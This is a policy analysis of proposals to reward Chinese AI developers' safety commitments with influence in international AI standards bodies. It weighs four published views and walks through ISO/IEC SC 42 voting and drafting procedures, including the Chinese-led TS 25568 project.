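# Influence in international AI standards bodies as a reward for Chinese developers' safety commitments

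## What AI standards bodies do and what the proposed exchange is

In international standards bodies, countries, companies and engineers agree on technical documents that others use to build, test, buy and regulate products. Several of these bodies now write AI standards, and Chinese agencies and companies have worked for years to gain influence in them. One proposal in AI governance is that Chinese AI developers make public promises about safety and in return gain credibility and a larger part in writing the standards. Whether this exchange makes sense depends on what a firm gains from shaping a standard and on who controls entry to the committees.

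### Standards, and how a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard is a published technical document that a recognised body has approved and that others may choose or be required to follow. According to HL7 UK, a British health-data standards group, the formal definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also requires the document to be based on consensus and to serve "common and repeated use".

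The familiar examples of standards let products fit together. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment think tank analysis, points to shipping containers, whose standard dimensions let ships and ports everywhere stack them. It also points to power outlets, where countries never agreed on a standard and travellers struggle to charge their phones. AI standards so far look rather different. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sorts standards by purpose, from terminology and management processes to measurement, product testing and interfaces, and finds that the standards committees concentrated on terminology before they began to move towards management and risk. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems, not how to build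 them.

Most international standards are voluntary. Sheehan and Feldgoise regard this as the main defence against bad ones, since companies can ignore those that do not suit them. Yet a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid, most directly through law. As Fort notes, a standard becomes binding when policymakers refer to it in regulation, and the European Union is relying on its own regional standards bodies for documents to underpin its AI Act. China works in a similar way. *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), by SESEC, a European post that follows Chinese standardisation, describes three voluntary national standards for large language models meant to support binding rules on synthetic media and generative AI services. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) argued that Chinese domestic standards act more like regulation,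 because auditors can hold companies to them even where no law makes them compulsory.

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are also supposed to use international standards instead of their own when standards determine which products may enter a market. A standard that a committee finishes in Geneva can therefore end up in the regulations of countries that hardly took part in writing it.

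Contracts can also make a standard binding without legislation. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Chinese railway companies' funding packages abroad often require Chinese standards, which can leave the recipient dependent on Chinese firms for maintenance. They found few documented cases beyond railways, but a ministry or a hospital can also make a standard a condition of a tender, and a supplier that does not meet it loses the sale.

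### What a firm gains by shaping one

The most obvious benefit of influencing a standard is that a firm may not have to change its products. If the final text describes what the firm already does, its rivals have to adapt instead. Drafting is laborious, and according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the people who write the early drafts often have an outsized effect on the result.

Experts from Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, are contributing to a Chinese-led ISO/IEC document on addressing risks in generative AI. SESEC found that the same people were the main drafters of a parallel Chinese national standard, for which they borrowed the framework of the international text. This saves some work, but Alibaba Cloud's expert told the Chinese committee that the technical specifications would need such substantial changes to suit conditions in China that the national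 document would probably not count as an adoption of the international one. In that case, the company would still have two different standards to follow.

The trade rules also make standards important for market access. A company whose product already meets an international standard can more easily enter any country that bases its regulations on that standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that a government can also use the rules to protect its home market by getting its domestic standard through a weak international body, then imposing it on foreign competitors as the "international" one.

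In telecommunications, the best-known gain from standards is patent royalties. When a standard requires a patented technique, as 5G mobile network standards do, everyone who builds to it owes the patent's owner a royalty. I expect this to matter less in AI for now, since a glossary or a risk-management procedure contains little to patent.

Interface standards could change that. The Chinese committee is drafting a series of standards on how AI agents identify, find and call on one another, which is closer to the pattern in telecommunications.

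The reputational benefit of influence over standards is harder to measure. DigiChina describes a long-standing concern in Beijing that Chinese representatives were absent when others set the rules of the global internet, and a wish for what officials call the "right to speak". The same analysis cites a popular Chinese saying that ranks companies by what they produce, with those that write standards at the top, those that develop technology below them and those that only manufacture goods last.

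### Who sits in the three bodies

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national bodies, each the only organisation representing its country. The two run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes their AI standards.

JTC 1 voted to create SC 42 at its plenary meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* reports that the vote was unanimous and justifies the new group partly by the need to address the concerns of governments and society. An American, Wael William Diab, became chair, and the American national body supplied the committee manager. China hosted the first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* reports that delegates there passed a resolution adding societal concerns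 to the work programme, in response to comments from ISO's management board, and that the parent organisations completed their ratification in May.

Working groups draft the standards, each chaired by a convenor. A project editor drafts one standard and proposes how to resolve comments on it. People from China have held both roles. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists Ning Sun, from the Chinese national body, as convenor of the group on computational approaches to AI, and Wanzhong Ma, also from China, as an earlier project editor of a report on the same subject. The joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026) require convenors and editors to set aside any national position, and ask editors to follow the group's instructions. In practice, though, whoever words a compromise has some say over its content. Below, "voice" means the ability to place items on a body's agenda, hold these drafting roles and win votes.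 In SC 42, each country has one vote.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can join as sector members. It has tried to gain a larger role in AI through preparatory focus groups and an annual summit, but Fort thinks its more political setting hampers it. Several large American companies have dropped out of its standards work.

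The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individuals and firms take part in their own name. Fort does not consider it truly international because so many participants are based in the United States. Chinese specialists take part nonetheless. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) records that a Chinese working group on knowledge graphs (structured databases of facts and their relations) lists a series of IEEE standards among its output.

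The bodies' different membership rules matter for any bargain with developers. A company can join the ITU or the IEEE itself, but it cannot join ISO or IEC, where its engineers normally take part as experts appointed by a national body.

### The Chinese side

China's national body is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). A domestic committee under SAC mirrors SC 42, following its drafts and preparing Chinese contributions. The committee first met in August 2020, according to SESEC (2020). Its secretariat is run by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CESI had earlier led the drafting of a January 2018 white paper on AI standards with more than two dozen companies, associations and academic organisations. The ministry also represents China in the ITU and oversees the China Academy of Information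 and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that also works on standards.

State officials hold the senior posts on the mirror committee's parent committee. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists a chairman from the industry ministry and vice chairmen who include officials of the Central Military Commission's equipment department and the defence-industry regulator. Companies are far more numerous, with 602 enterprise members on the mirror committee in July 2025. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, has been leading work with Alibaba Cloud on a national standard for grading how well enterprises use AI. A ministry institute, a company or an engineer with a specialism to defend may therefore represent China in a standards meeting, and each may want influence for different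 reasons.

### Safety commitments and the exchange

A safety commitment is a public, voluntary promise by a developer about testing, risk thresholds, disclosure or safeguards for its models. For example, a developer might promise to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, or to state in advance what level of risk would lead it to withhold a model.

A developer can write a safety commitment alone or with a few others, or sign a text that a government or an industry group has prepared, and this can take weeks. A standard commonly takes years because it has to get through comments from many countries. Unlike joining standards work, making a commitment requires nobody's permission. The largest difference is that standards come with a practice of conformity assessment, in which the firm itself or an outside auditor compares what the firm does with the text. A commitment has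 no such practice unless the parties that wrote it create one, and outsiders often have little beyond the developer's own account.

Standards and safety commitments can overlap. In October 2025 China published a national standard for assessing an organisation's capacity to manage AI risk, with graded risk levels and a quantitative method that developers, users and third parties can apply. A developer that promised to meet this standard would turn a loose commitment into one that an auditor could test.

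The proposed exchange offers voice in return for commitments. For that to work, voice has to be an excludable benefit, one that can be kept from those who do not meet a condition. Published standards fail this test. Sheehan and Feldgoise call them effectively public goods, and although ISO and IEC charge for most of their texts, a developer that has promised nothing can buy a copy like anyone else. Any reward must therefore lie in the writing. The exchange then rests on four conditions:

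1. Chinese developers want voice in the standards bodies.
2. Someone can grant that voice or withhold it.
3. Safety commitments are a reason to grant it.
4. The commitments, or the standards, change what developers do.

All four must hold at once. The evidence that Chinese organizations want influence comes mostly from state bodies. For example, the mirror committee's international working group plans to take leading roles in standards on AI governance and trustworthiness. A model developer with few customers abroad may care much less about it. ISO and IEC give every national body the right to take part, so participation cannot be withheld and cannot serve as the reward. Other delegations can still decline to back a Chinese convenor or proposal, so their support might be open to a bargain.

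The exchange depends partly on whether delegates treat a developer's safety commitments as a reason to give it influence. A delegate can judge a Chinese draft on generative AI risk on its merits, and may or may not care what the drafter's employer has promised about its own models. The exchange also depends on developers promising more than they already do, since otherwise they would gain influence without making their models any safer. The following sections examine these conditions, beginning with the positions people have taken on the exchange as a whole.

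## Four views on rewarding safety commitments with influence over standards

Most writers on China and AI standards argue about whether growing Chinese participation is a threat. They less often ask whether anyone could offer influence over standards in exchange for safety commitments, so readers usually have to infer their views on that exchange from what they believe about the standards committees. The four views below differ on how much control anyone has over Chinese influence and on whether more of it would be good or bad in itself.

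### The exchange view: influence as payment for safety

The closest published work does not propose exchanging influence over standards for safety commitments. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) provides the economic logic, Fort describes a possible forum, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveys what else negotiators might offer. All three mainly recommend other things, and the case that follows is a reconstruction that goes further than any of them.

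The case for offering this influence as a reward begins with the standards committees, where Chinese and American engineers still edit the same documents. Fort notes that both countries have many experts who know the procedures well. Cihon adds that standards bodies have long experience bringing rival experts to a consensus, which does not require unanimity and often comes through small changes to a text. A Chinese developer that wants foreign engineers to take its drafts seriously has a reason to care about its reputation with them.

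Cihon also explains why a developer might need a reward to make safety commitments. Some standards, such as the Wi-Fi protocol, need no enforcement because a device that ignores them cannot connect to others. Pollution rules do need it, because a factory that cuts its emissions bears the full cost while its neighbours get most of the benefit. Each firm does better by ignoring the rule, whatever the others do, a structure game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Cihon argues that an institution can change a firm's interests if it creates benefits that only compliant firms receive and has some way of enforcing the rule.

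One of his examples is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Certification requires regular audits and can cost more than $100,000 per facility. There were still over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, because a certificate improves a firm's standing with environmental regulators.

Safety testing of AI models is more like pollution control than like adopting a Wi-Fi standard, because a developer that delays a release to test for dangerous capabilities loses sales, and many of the people it protects are not its customers. On the exchange view, influence in the standards bodies could reward this developer for testing, much as an ISO 14001 certificate rewards a factory for managing its environmental impact.

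There is a simple test of whether that would work. Suppose influence is worth *v* to a developer and keeping a safety commitment costs it *c*. Let *p* be the probability that it gains influence if it makes the commitment, and *q* the probability that it gains influence anyway. The offer gives the developer enough reason to keep a costly commitment only if

(*p* − *q*) × *v* > *c*

A developer that would gain influence over standards anyway has no reason to make safety commitments to get it. A commitment that requires nothing of the developer easily passes the test, but it probably doesn't improve safety.

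Fort comes closest to describing where the parties might strike such a bargain. She sets out three ways to involve AI safety institutes, the government bodies that employ technical staff to evaluate AI models, in standards. In the second, the institutes negotiate directly with a Chinese counterpart, such as CAICT or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. She thinks this smaller forum would suit management standards that build mutual trust, for example on how developers should respond to incidents and recover from them. It could work faster than SC 42, though it would mostly leave out industry and other countries. China might hesitate to join a group made up largely of American allies, so she allows for a version with only two parties. Her proposal does not require Chinese developers to make a commitment first, a condition that an advocate of the exchange would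 add.

Scholefield and colleagues review proposals made since 2023 for international agreements on AI safety. The incentives they found include joint research, a share of AI resources and technology, and access to trade. In a proposal by Robert Trager and others, an international organisation would certify countries against safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest, so market access would be the reward for meeting the standards. An advocate of offering influence over the standards instead could argue that it gives away less, since backing a Chinese project editor doesn't involve handing over chips or model weights. But that influence may also be worth little to a developer.

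The record of existing commitments is a problem for this view. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, signed the voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. As of late 2025, none of them had published its promised safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and firms from other countries had also failed to publish theirs. Advocates could reply that firms neglect promises nobody rewards, but the same record gives foreign delegates a reason not to grant influence before firms keep their promises.

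### The open-access view: little to sell

Sheehan and Feldgoise argue in their 2023 analysis that a view they found common in Washington misunderstands how standards are made. In this view, China is taking over international standards bodies and using them to advance its plans for technological dominance. Sheehan and Feldgoise do not consider the Chinese Communist Party a trustworthy actor in these bodies, and they accept that the Chinese government has tried to manipulate international organisations.

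A government that wants to force through a bad standard has to get it approved and then get people to use it. Approval requires consensus among specialists from rival firms and countries, and as more of them join a committee, each one's vote counts for less. If the factions cannot agree, the committee can publish several options and let the market choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did. Standards are voluntary, so firms can also ignore the result. Sheehan and Feldgoise regard the ITU as the most vulnerable body because its procedures are less rigorous.

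Sheehan and Feldgoise judged how common manipulation is by reading fifteen submissions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more asserted that the concern existed. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. They call their conclusion tentative and acknowledge that organisations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. Fifteen submissions from 2021 about standards in general are also weak evidence about AI committees.

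Broader data support the same conclusion. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) uses more than two decades of ISO and IEC records. The study found that China had become the most active participant across the two organisations, but that its rise mostly matched its economic growth and innovation output. European countries held more positions than their innovation would predict. The study found no sign yet that any country had captured the bodies, but warned that the risk could grow.

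If this is right, access is hard to offer as a reward, because China's national body already has the right to take part in ISO and IEC. In the inequality above, *q* is therefore close to *p*. A foreign government could try to lower *q* by threatening exclusion, but Sheehan and Feldgoise report that American and European standards experts think summarily excluding China would probably destroy the international system, so Chinese developers would have little reason to believe the threat.

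The value of influence, *v*, may also be lower than it seems. The procedures that prevent China from forcing through a bad standard also prevent a Chinese firm that has earned goodwill from dictating a standard's text, though a drafting role is still useful.

The American think tank Brookings (2024) worries instead that government engagement can undermine the bottom-up, research-driven approach that makes the standards system effective. Governments would knowingly take that risk if they traded convenorships for safety promises.

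An advocate of the exchange could stop offering access and instead offer support for Chinese drafts and convenors in return for safety commitments. But Sheehan and Feldgoise describe committees as responding to the quality of a proposal. In their account, some Chinese participants are well resourced and produce good submissions, while others offer weak ones that the group quickly dismisses. Neither outcome depends on how the participant's employer tests its models.

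Their own remedy for Chinese influence is to bring in more people from elsewhere. They cite an estimate that a single standards engineer costs more than $300,000 a year, which keeps most small companies and civil society groups out. They want the US government to subsidise these groups and to speed up visas so that more meetings can take place in the United States. This would dilute Chinese influence without anyone having to withhold it.

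### The security view: influence to contest

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, agree that Chinese participation is already extensive and conclude that the United States should compete with it. They argue that the Communist Party's political priorities pervade China's AI rules, which treat model safety primarily as regime security.

Wong and Fedasiuk cite CAICT's AI safety benchmark, which scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. They also cite TC260-003, a Chinese security requirement for generative AI, under which developers must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. They add that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989. Removing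 the basic filters from a local copy leaves the political slant, which comes from the training data.

They describe three ways this approach could spread abroad. The first is through the standards bodies, where Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC in 2025, and Chinese organisations tried to lead the development of 285 international standards. They concede that observers disagree about whether such numbers reflect real expertise or an effort to maximise volume. The second is through regional agreements, such as an AI safety network that China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to launch in 2026. They consider the third, infrastructure, the most consequential, because China can supply data centres, models and training together with its own way of governing them.

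If a Chinese developer promises to test its models for safety, and the tests include whether a model respects official positions on Taiwan, foreign delegates who reward the promise would also be rewarding censorship. This objection is weaker against a commitment limited to aims the two countries share. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that there are some, such as preventing would-be bioterrorists and cybercriminals from misusing AI, and a bargain could cover only those. The content rules they describe are also domestic, so they do not by themselves show that anything similar has entered an international standard.

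Their commercial argument applies even to a narrow bargain. They believe that countries strengthen their own companies by setting standards, and that the spread of Chinese rules raises American companies' costs. They also think Beijing gains diplomatically from taking part, even if its engagement is more performative than substantive. On this view, greater influence for Chinese developers harms the United States, whatever those developers promise in return.

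The Trump administration took a similar view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration intends to use its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the US national body in ISO, so the policy directly concerns the delegations ANSI organises. ABS-CBN's news report *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* quotes a blunter phrase from the plan, "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies".

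Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* describes this little-noticed passage as the crux of the US-China contest over AI governance. It also notes that the administration generally doesn't support United Nations agencies but appears to see the importance of the ITU, whose groups have published more than 150 AI-related standards. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese one in Shanghai. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* describes the Chinese plan as more narrowly focused on international governance, standards and norms.

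A policy of countering Chinese influence lowers *p*. A Chinese developer could make every promise that foreign delegates wanted and still meet American opposition in the committee. The United States has only one vote in SC 42, so its delegates would need other countries to join them, which may be difficult. In *Noteworthy* (2025), the Center for a New American Security's annotated edition of the plan, Vivek Chilukuri of the Washington think tank points to a tension between calling publicly for American dominance and asking allies to build on American technology.

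The same plan opens with the claim "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," which implies that standards follow from market share more than from committee seats. Wong and Fedasiuk similarly rank infrastructure above the standards bodies, citing more than $22 billion in Chinese digital infrastructure investment and contracts across 106 countries since 2017. If they are right, a Chinese company can spread its practices by selling abroad, and offering it a drafting role may not be enough to change how it handles safety.

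### The participation view: joint work without a price

Cihon uses the idea of excludable benefits to explain why some standards need enforcement, but he does not propose a bargain with Chinese developers based on it. In 2019, the leading labs that worried about AI risk were absent from standards work, and he urged them to join it and use standards to spread a culture of safety.

He has in mind a gradual process in which rivals meet in a committee and first agree on definitions and measurements, which gives them a shared framework for stricter agreements later. He compares this with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a general framework that prepared the way for the enforceable Montreal Protocol. Outsiders can also learn something about a lab's practices from its public commitment to a particular standard, without the lab having to publish its research. If a Chinese and an American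 developer both committed to the same procedure for making systems fail safely, each would learn a little about the other.

In this sequence the commitment refers to an existing standard, whereas the exchange requires the commitment first. Chinese participants already have reasons to take part, so they need no reward for joining. Cihon quotes the 2018 CESI white paper, which recommended that China promote universal principles and standards to ensure the safety of AI.

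Cihon also notes that firms adopt standards that make their products compatible or easier to sell, but need outside pressure to adopt ones that only impose costs. That pressure is weaker the further a practice is from an ordinary market transaction. A hospital can insist on a certified product, but it has little reason to ask how a developer conducts its early research. Cihon therefore thinks a safety standard for basic research is unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community. WTO rules would not help, because they cover only products and related processes.

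Advocates of the exchange can use this concession. If costly standards need outside pressure, joint drafting alone may produce documents that developers follow only when convenient, and the prospect of influence is one possible source of pressure. Supporters of participation could reply that regulators and large customers can supply more pressure, as they did for environmental management.

Fort extends the argument to AI safety institutes. In her most inclusive model, the institutes advise their national bodies and try to get their experts nominated to SC 42's working groups. She thinks this model is the easiest to put into practice, because SC 42 had published 31 AI standards by 2024 and was developing 35 more. But it is slow, since ISO and IEC committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

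She therefore also proposes a faster track, in which the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI write standards among themselves and then submit them to SC 42. The signatories include the United States, the European Union and Japan, but not China. Fort assigns safety thresholds to this group because its members have similar values and appetites for risk. In her second model, China would help write incident-response plans but would see the thresholds only once a text existed. She recognises that China might regard the smaller group's standards as illegitimate. Even a proposal that favours cooperation initially excludes Chinese participants from some of the most important safety drafting, which is hard to reconcile with offering them a larger part in it as a reward.

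The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is a more recent example of joint work, from outside the standards bodies. Its co-leads were Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. Its listed contributors include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as the British Standards Institution and the AI risk organisation SaferAI.

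The writing group calls for coordinated verification, so that outsiders can check developers' safety commitments, compare them and follow them over time. This would supply much of what existing commitments lack, and the group's summary proposes no reward for it. However, the group states that its conclusions do not represent the position of any institution, so being named in the list does not commit a company to anything. Wong and Fedasiuk would probably count such a publication among the reputational gains they describe.

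### Where the views divide

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether delegates can withhold influence and whether they consider a developer's safety record at all. The security view also includes a judgement about national interest, and someone who thinks any gain in Chinese influence harms the United States could reject the exchange even if it made Chinese models safer. The table's entries for the exchange view come from the reconstruction. The other writers seldom discuss safety commitments directly, so several of their entries, including most of those on what would change their minds, are inferred from their wider arguments.

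| View | Chinese developers want voice | Someone can grant or withhold it | Commitments are a reason to grant it | Commitments or standards change practice | Evidence that would change its holders' minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange (reconstructed from Cihon, Fort, and Scholefield and colleagues) | Accepts | Accepts for support and leading roles, though not for basic access | Accepts | Accepts, if someone checks them | Delegates ignore safety records when they choose convenors and editors |
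| Open-access (Sheehan and Feldgoise) | Accepts for Chinese participants in general | Mostly denies, since consensus rules limit every faction and exclusion would wreck the system | Doubts, since committees respond to the quality of drafts | Takes no position on commitments; expects firms to ignore standards they find useless | A wide survey of participants finds frequent and successful Chinese manipulation |
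| Security (Wong and Fedasiuk; US AI Action Plan) | Accepts for the Chinese state and its firms, and treats it as a danger | Accepts in part, since the United States and its allies can compete for influence | Denies | Accepts that standards shape practice, but fears they will spread political control | Chinese-led standards stay free of political content, and wider Chinese influence does not disadvantage American firms |
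| Participation (Cihon; Fort) | Accepts | Considers it unnecessary | Considers it unnecessary, since trust grows from joint work | Accepts for standards, if regulators or customers add pressure | Developers take part for years without changing how they test or release models |

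## How a proposal becomes an ISO/IEC AI standard

Supporters and critics of the exchange disagree about whether anyone can withhold influence in SC 42, and the committee's procedures partly settle the question. An engineer from a Chinese company can lead the drafting of a standard only if SC 42 accepts the project and appoints that engineer. ISO and IEC publish the rules for both decisions in Part 1 of their joint Directives. ISO (2026) told its committees that a single new edition would take effect on 5 October 2026, replacing the older Directives and JTC 1's separate supplement. The thresholds below come from the new edition, but SC 42 held the 2024 votes described later under the older rules.

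### Who votes, and at which stage

Only national bodies vote. Any of them may register as a participating member (P-member) of SC 42, and must then vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. Others can follow the work as observers. ISO or IEC can demote a P-member to observer if it stops attending meetings and sends no experts, or if it fails to vote in a ballot, but it has a right to become a P-member again after twelve months. SC 42 therefore cannot permanently take away China's vote.

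An International Standard normally goes through two ballots near the end of the process, an enquiry and a final approval. A technical specification, which committees use when a subject is still developing, goes through only one. ISO/IEC TS 25568, the guidance on generative AI risks that Alibaba Cloud's experts are helping to write, is a technical specification.

| Stage | Who decides | What it takes |
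|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members, in a ballot of 12 weeks (or 8, if the chair shortens it) | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from at least five P-members (four in a committee with 16 or fewer) |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus |
| Committee draft | The committee's chair, after national bodies have had 8 to 16 weeks to comment | Consensus among P-members; if in doubt, two-thirds of those voting |
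| Approval of a technical specification | P-members, in 8 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members voting |
| Enquiry and approval of an International Standard | All national bodies, in 12 weeks and then 6 | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Publication | ISO and IEC's central offices | No vote |

### Proposing a project

National bodies can propose a standard, as can a committee's secretariat, another committee, the management boards and chief executives of ISO and IEC, and some non-profit organisations with a formal link to the committee. A company cannot propose one in its own name. The proposer completes a form that explains the need for the document, attaches at least an outline of the text and nominates a project leader. The committee's chair and secretariat should check the proposal within two weeks, and can add comments and recommendations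 to the form.

TS 25568 began as a Chinese proposal. A version of ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) dated 8 April 2024 lists SAC as the proposer and Qing An, who has an Alibaba email address, as the proposed project leader. In June, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, had an outline of the document from its roadmapping team. WG 3's convenor was David Filip, from Ireland.

The project entered the register as TS 25471 on 6 October 2024, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). When the ballot opened on 29 October, its number was TS 25568. The title and scope were unchanged, and neither record includes a reason for the new number.

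The proposer had also changed. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), the ballot form, lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and Heather Benko, the committee manager, who works for ANSI, as the contact. Qing An was still the proposed project leader, and the target publication date was still 20 January 2027. The justification was almost word for word the one on SAC's April form.

SESEC describes the project as Chinese-led in its reporting on the Chinese mirror committee. This is compatible with the ballot form, because "Chinese-led" refers to where the project came from and who runs it, while the proposer is whoever puts it to the vote. SAC started the project and nominated an Alibaba employee to lead it. SC 42 then adopted the proposal as its own after WG 3 had worked on the outline. SC 42 handled other proposals similarly at its October 2024 meeting, where it asked Benko to launch ballots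 on several that working groups had recommended. TS 25568 was not among them, so the committee probably authorised its ballot separately.

The Directives do not recognise a country as the leader of a project. Once SC 42 accepts a proposal, the project belongs to the committee, and the project leader has to set aside any national position. Adoption by the committee may also have made the proposal easier to support, because WG 3's experts had already had a chance to comment on the outline and any delegation wary of a Chinese bid was voting on a committee proposal. If adoption did help, a Chinese proposer wins much of the support it needs while still in the working group, months before the formal vote.

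### How many votes stop a proposal

To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the P-members that vote. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a vote against that comes without a written justification. If *N* is the number of votes that count, the smallest number of votes against that can stop the proposal is

⌊*N* / 3⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

If 30 P-members cast votes that count, 11 votes against stop the project, because approval takes two-thirds, or 20 votes in favor. A delegation that objects to a Chinese proposal would therefore need ten others to join it, and China would need as many allies to block a proposal from someone else.

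Abstentions give each vote against more weight. If nine of the 30 members abstain, only 21 votes count, and eight votes against are enough to block the proposal. Votes against that lack a justification are not counted, which helps the proposal. With 19 votes for and 11 against, it fails with 63 per cent in favour. If two of the 11 gave no justification, 28 votes count and it passes with 68 per cent.

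A proposal that wins the vote can still fail if too few countries nominate experts to work on it. At least five P-members that voted in favour must nominate experts, or four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members. SC 42's resolutions from October 2024 mention delegations or office-holders from 20 countries, so its minimum is almost certainly five. The rule does not exclude the proposer's own country, so a Chinese proposal that comes with Chinese experts needs experts from only four other countries. If too few countries nominate experts, the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find more.

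This second condition lets a country oppose a project quietly by voting for it and sending nobody to work on it. This would rarely stop a project, however. If 20 members voted in favour, at least 16 of them would have to withhold their experts.

The ballot on TS 25568 closed on 22 January 2025. The project later reached the committee-draft stage, so SC 42 must have accepted it.

### Appointing the leader and the editor

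SC 42 appoints one leader for each project. It must consider the proposer's nominee but does not appear obliged to appoint them. The leader can be the working group's convenor, another expert or the committee manager. Leaders manage the schedule, report delays and normally run the group's discussions of the text. The committee must approve any change of leader during a project.

A committee may also appoint a project editor from the members of the working group. ISO presents this role as new and optional, and the project leader does the editing if nobody else holds it. SC 42 was already using the title at its October 2024 meeting, when it supported people as "Project Editor" based on forms used to propose a project leader. One person therefore seems to have done both jobs.

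Under the new rules, one person can lead a project and another can edit it. A delegation that is uneasy about a leader from a Chinese company could propose an editor from elsewhere without opposing the project. It could also support a Chinese editor under another leader. Giving a Chinese company one of these positions would be a smaller favour than giving it both, and easier to agree on.

### From working draft to publication

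The experts who write the working draft act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. The project leader works with them until they reach consensus. If they want to expand the document's scope or make significant technical changes to the project, two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree. A leader therefore has considerable say over wording but cannot take the document beyond what the committee approved.

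The committee draft is the main opportunity for national bodies to influence the technical content. Each collects views at home before commenting. For example, BSI, the British national body, takes public comments on TS 25568 through its page *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. The committee has to respond to every comment it receives.

The chair then decides whether the P-members have reached consensus, consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and manager decide what counts as sustained opposition. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but opponents of the draft have no veto. This gives the committee's leadership a lot of discretion, and in SC 42 Americans have much of it. ANSI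 holds the secretariat, which supplies the manager and nominates the chair, subject to approval by two-thirds of JTC 1's P-members. The manager and chair must both act in a purely international capacity.

SAC's original form gave 20 August 2025 as the start date for the committee-draft consultation on TS 25568. The consultation opened more than eight months late, on 8 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026). That was still the latest stage in the catalogue in June 2026. The consultation takes at least eight weeks, so the draft could have gone to its approval ballot in the second half of the year. Publication by January 2027 looks unlikely unless that ballot has already taken place.

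In the approval ballot, the P-members vote on the finished text of a technical specification. If 30 votes count, it again takes 11 against to stop it. An International Standard is easier to stop because no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it, so eight are enough if only the same 30 members vote. Other national bodies, including those that take no part in SC 42, can also vote on it. Opponents of a Chinese-led project therefore have a better chance of stopping it at the end if it is an International Standard.

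Choosing a technical specification also limits what the project leader gains. A committee can publish competing technical specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard, so a delegation that disliked TS 25568 could propose its own specification. Turning a technical specification into an International Standard requires another two-thirds vote.

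Under the new rules, ISO or IEC automatically cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. They can extend the deadline by up to a year, but only for an International Standard. If the 36 months for TS 25568 run from the close of its proposal ballot, they end in January 2028.

After a successful vote, the central office corrects any remaining errors. The project leader and committee manager see the text one last time before the office publishes it.

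### The objections at Versailles

At its plenary, or full committee meeting, in Versailles on 7–11 October 2024, SC 42 requested proposal ballots for six new documents and supported a nominee as editor of each (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). One document was a framework for describing machine-learning models, and its nominee was Wanzhong Ma, from China. The United Kingdom and the United States objected.

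| Proposed document | Nominee's country | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| Guidance on removing identifying details from training data | India | US | Brazil |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
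| Template for documenting an application's ethical implications | Korea | Germany, UK | Australia, Brazil |
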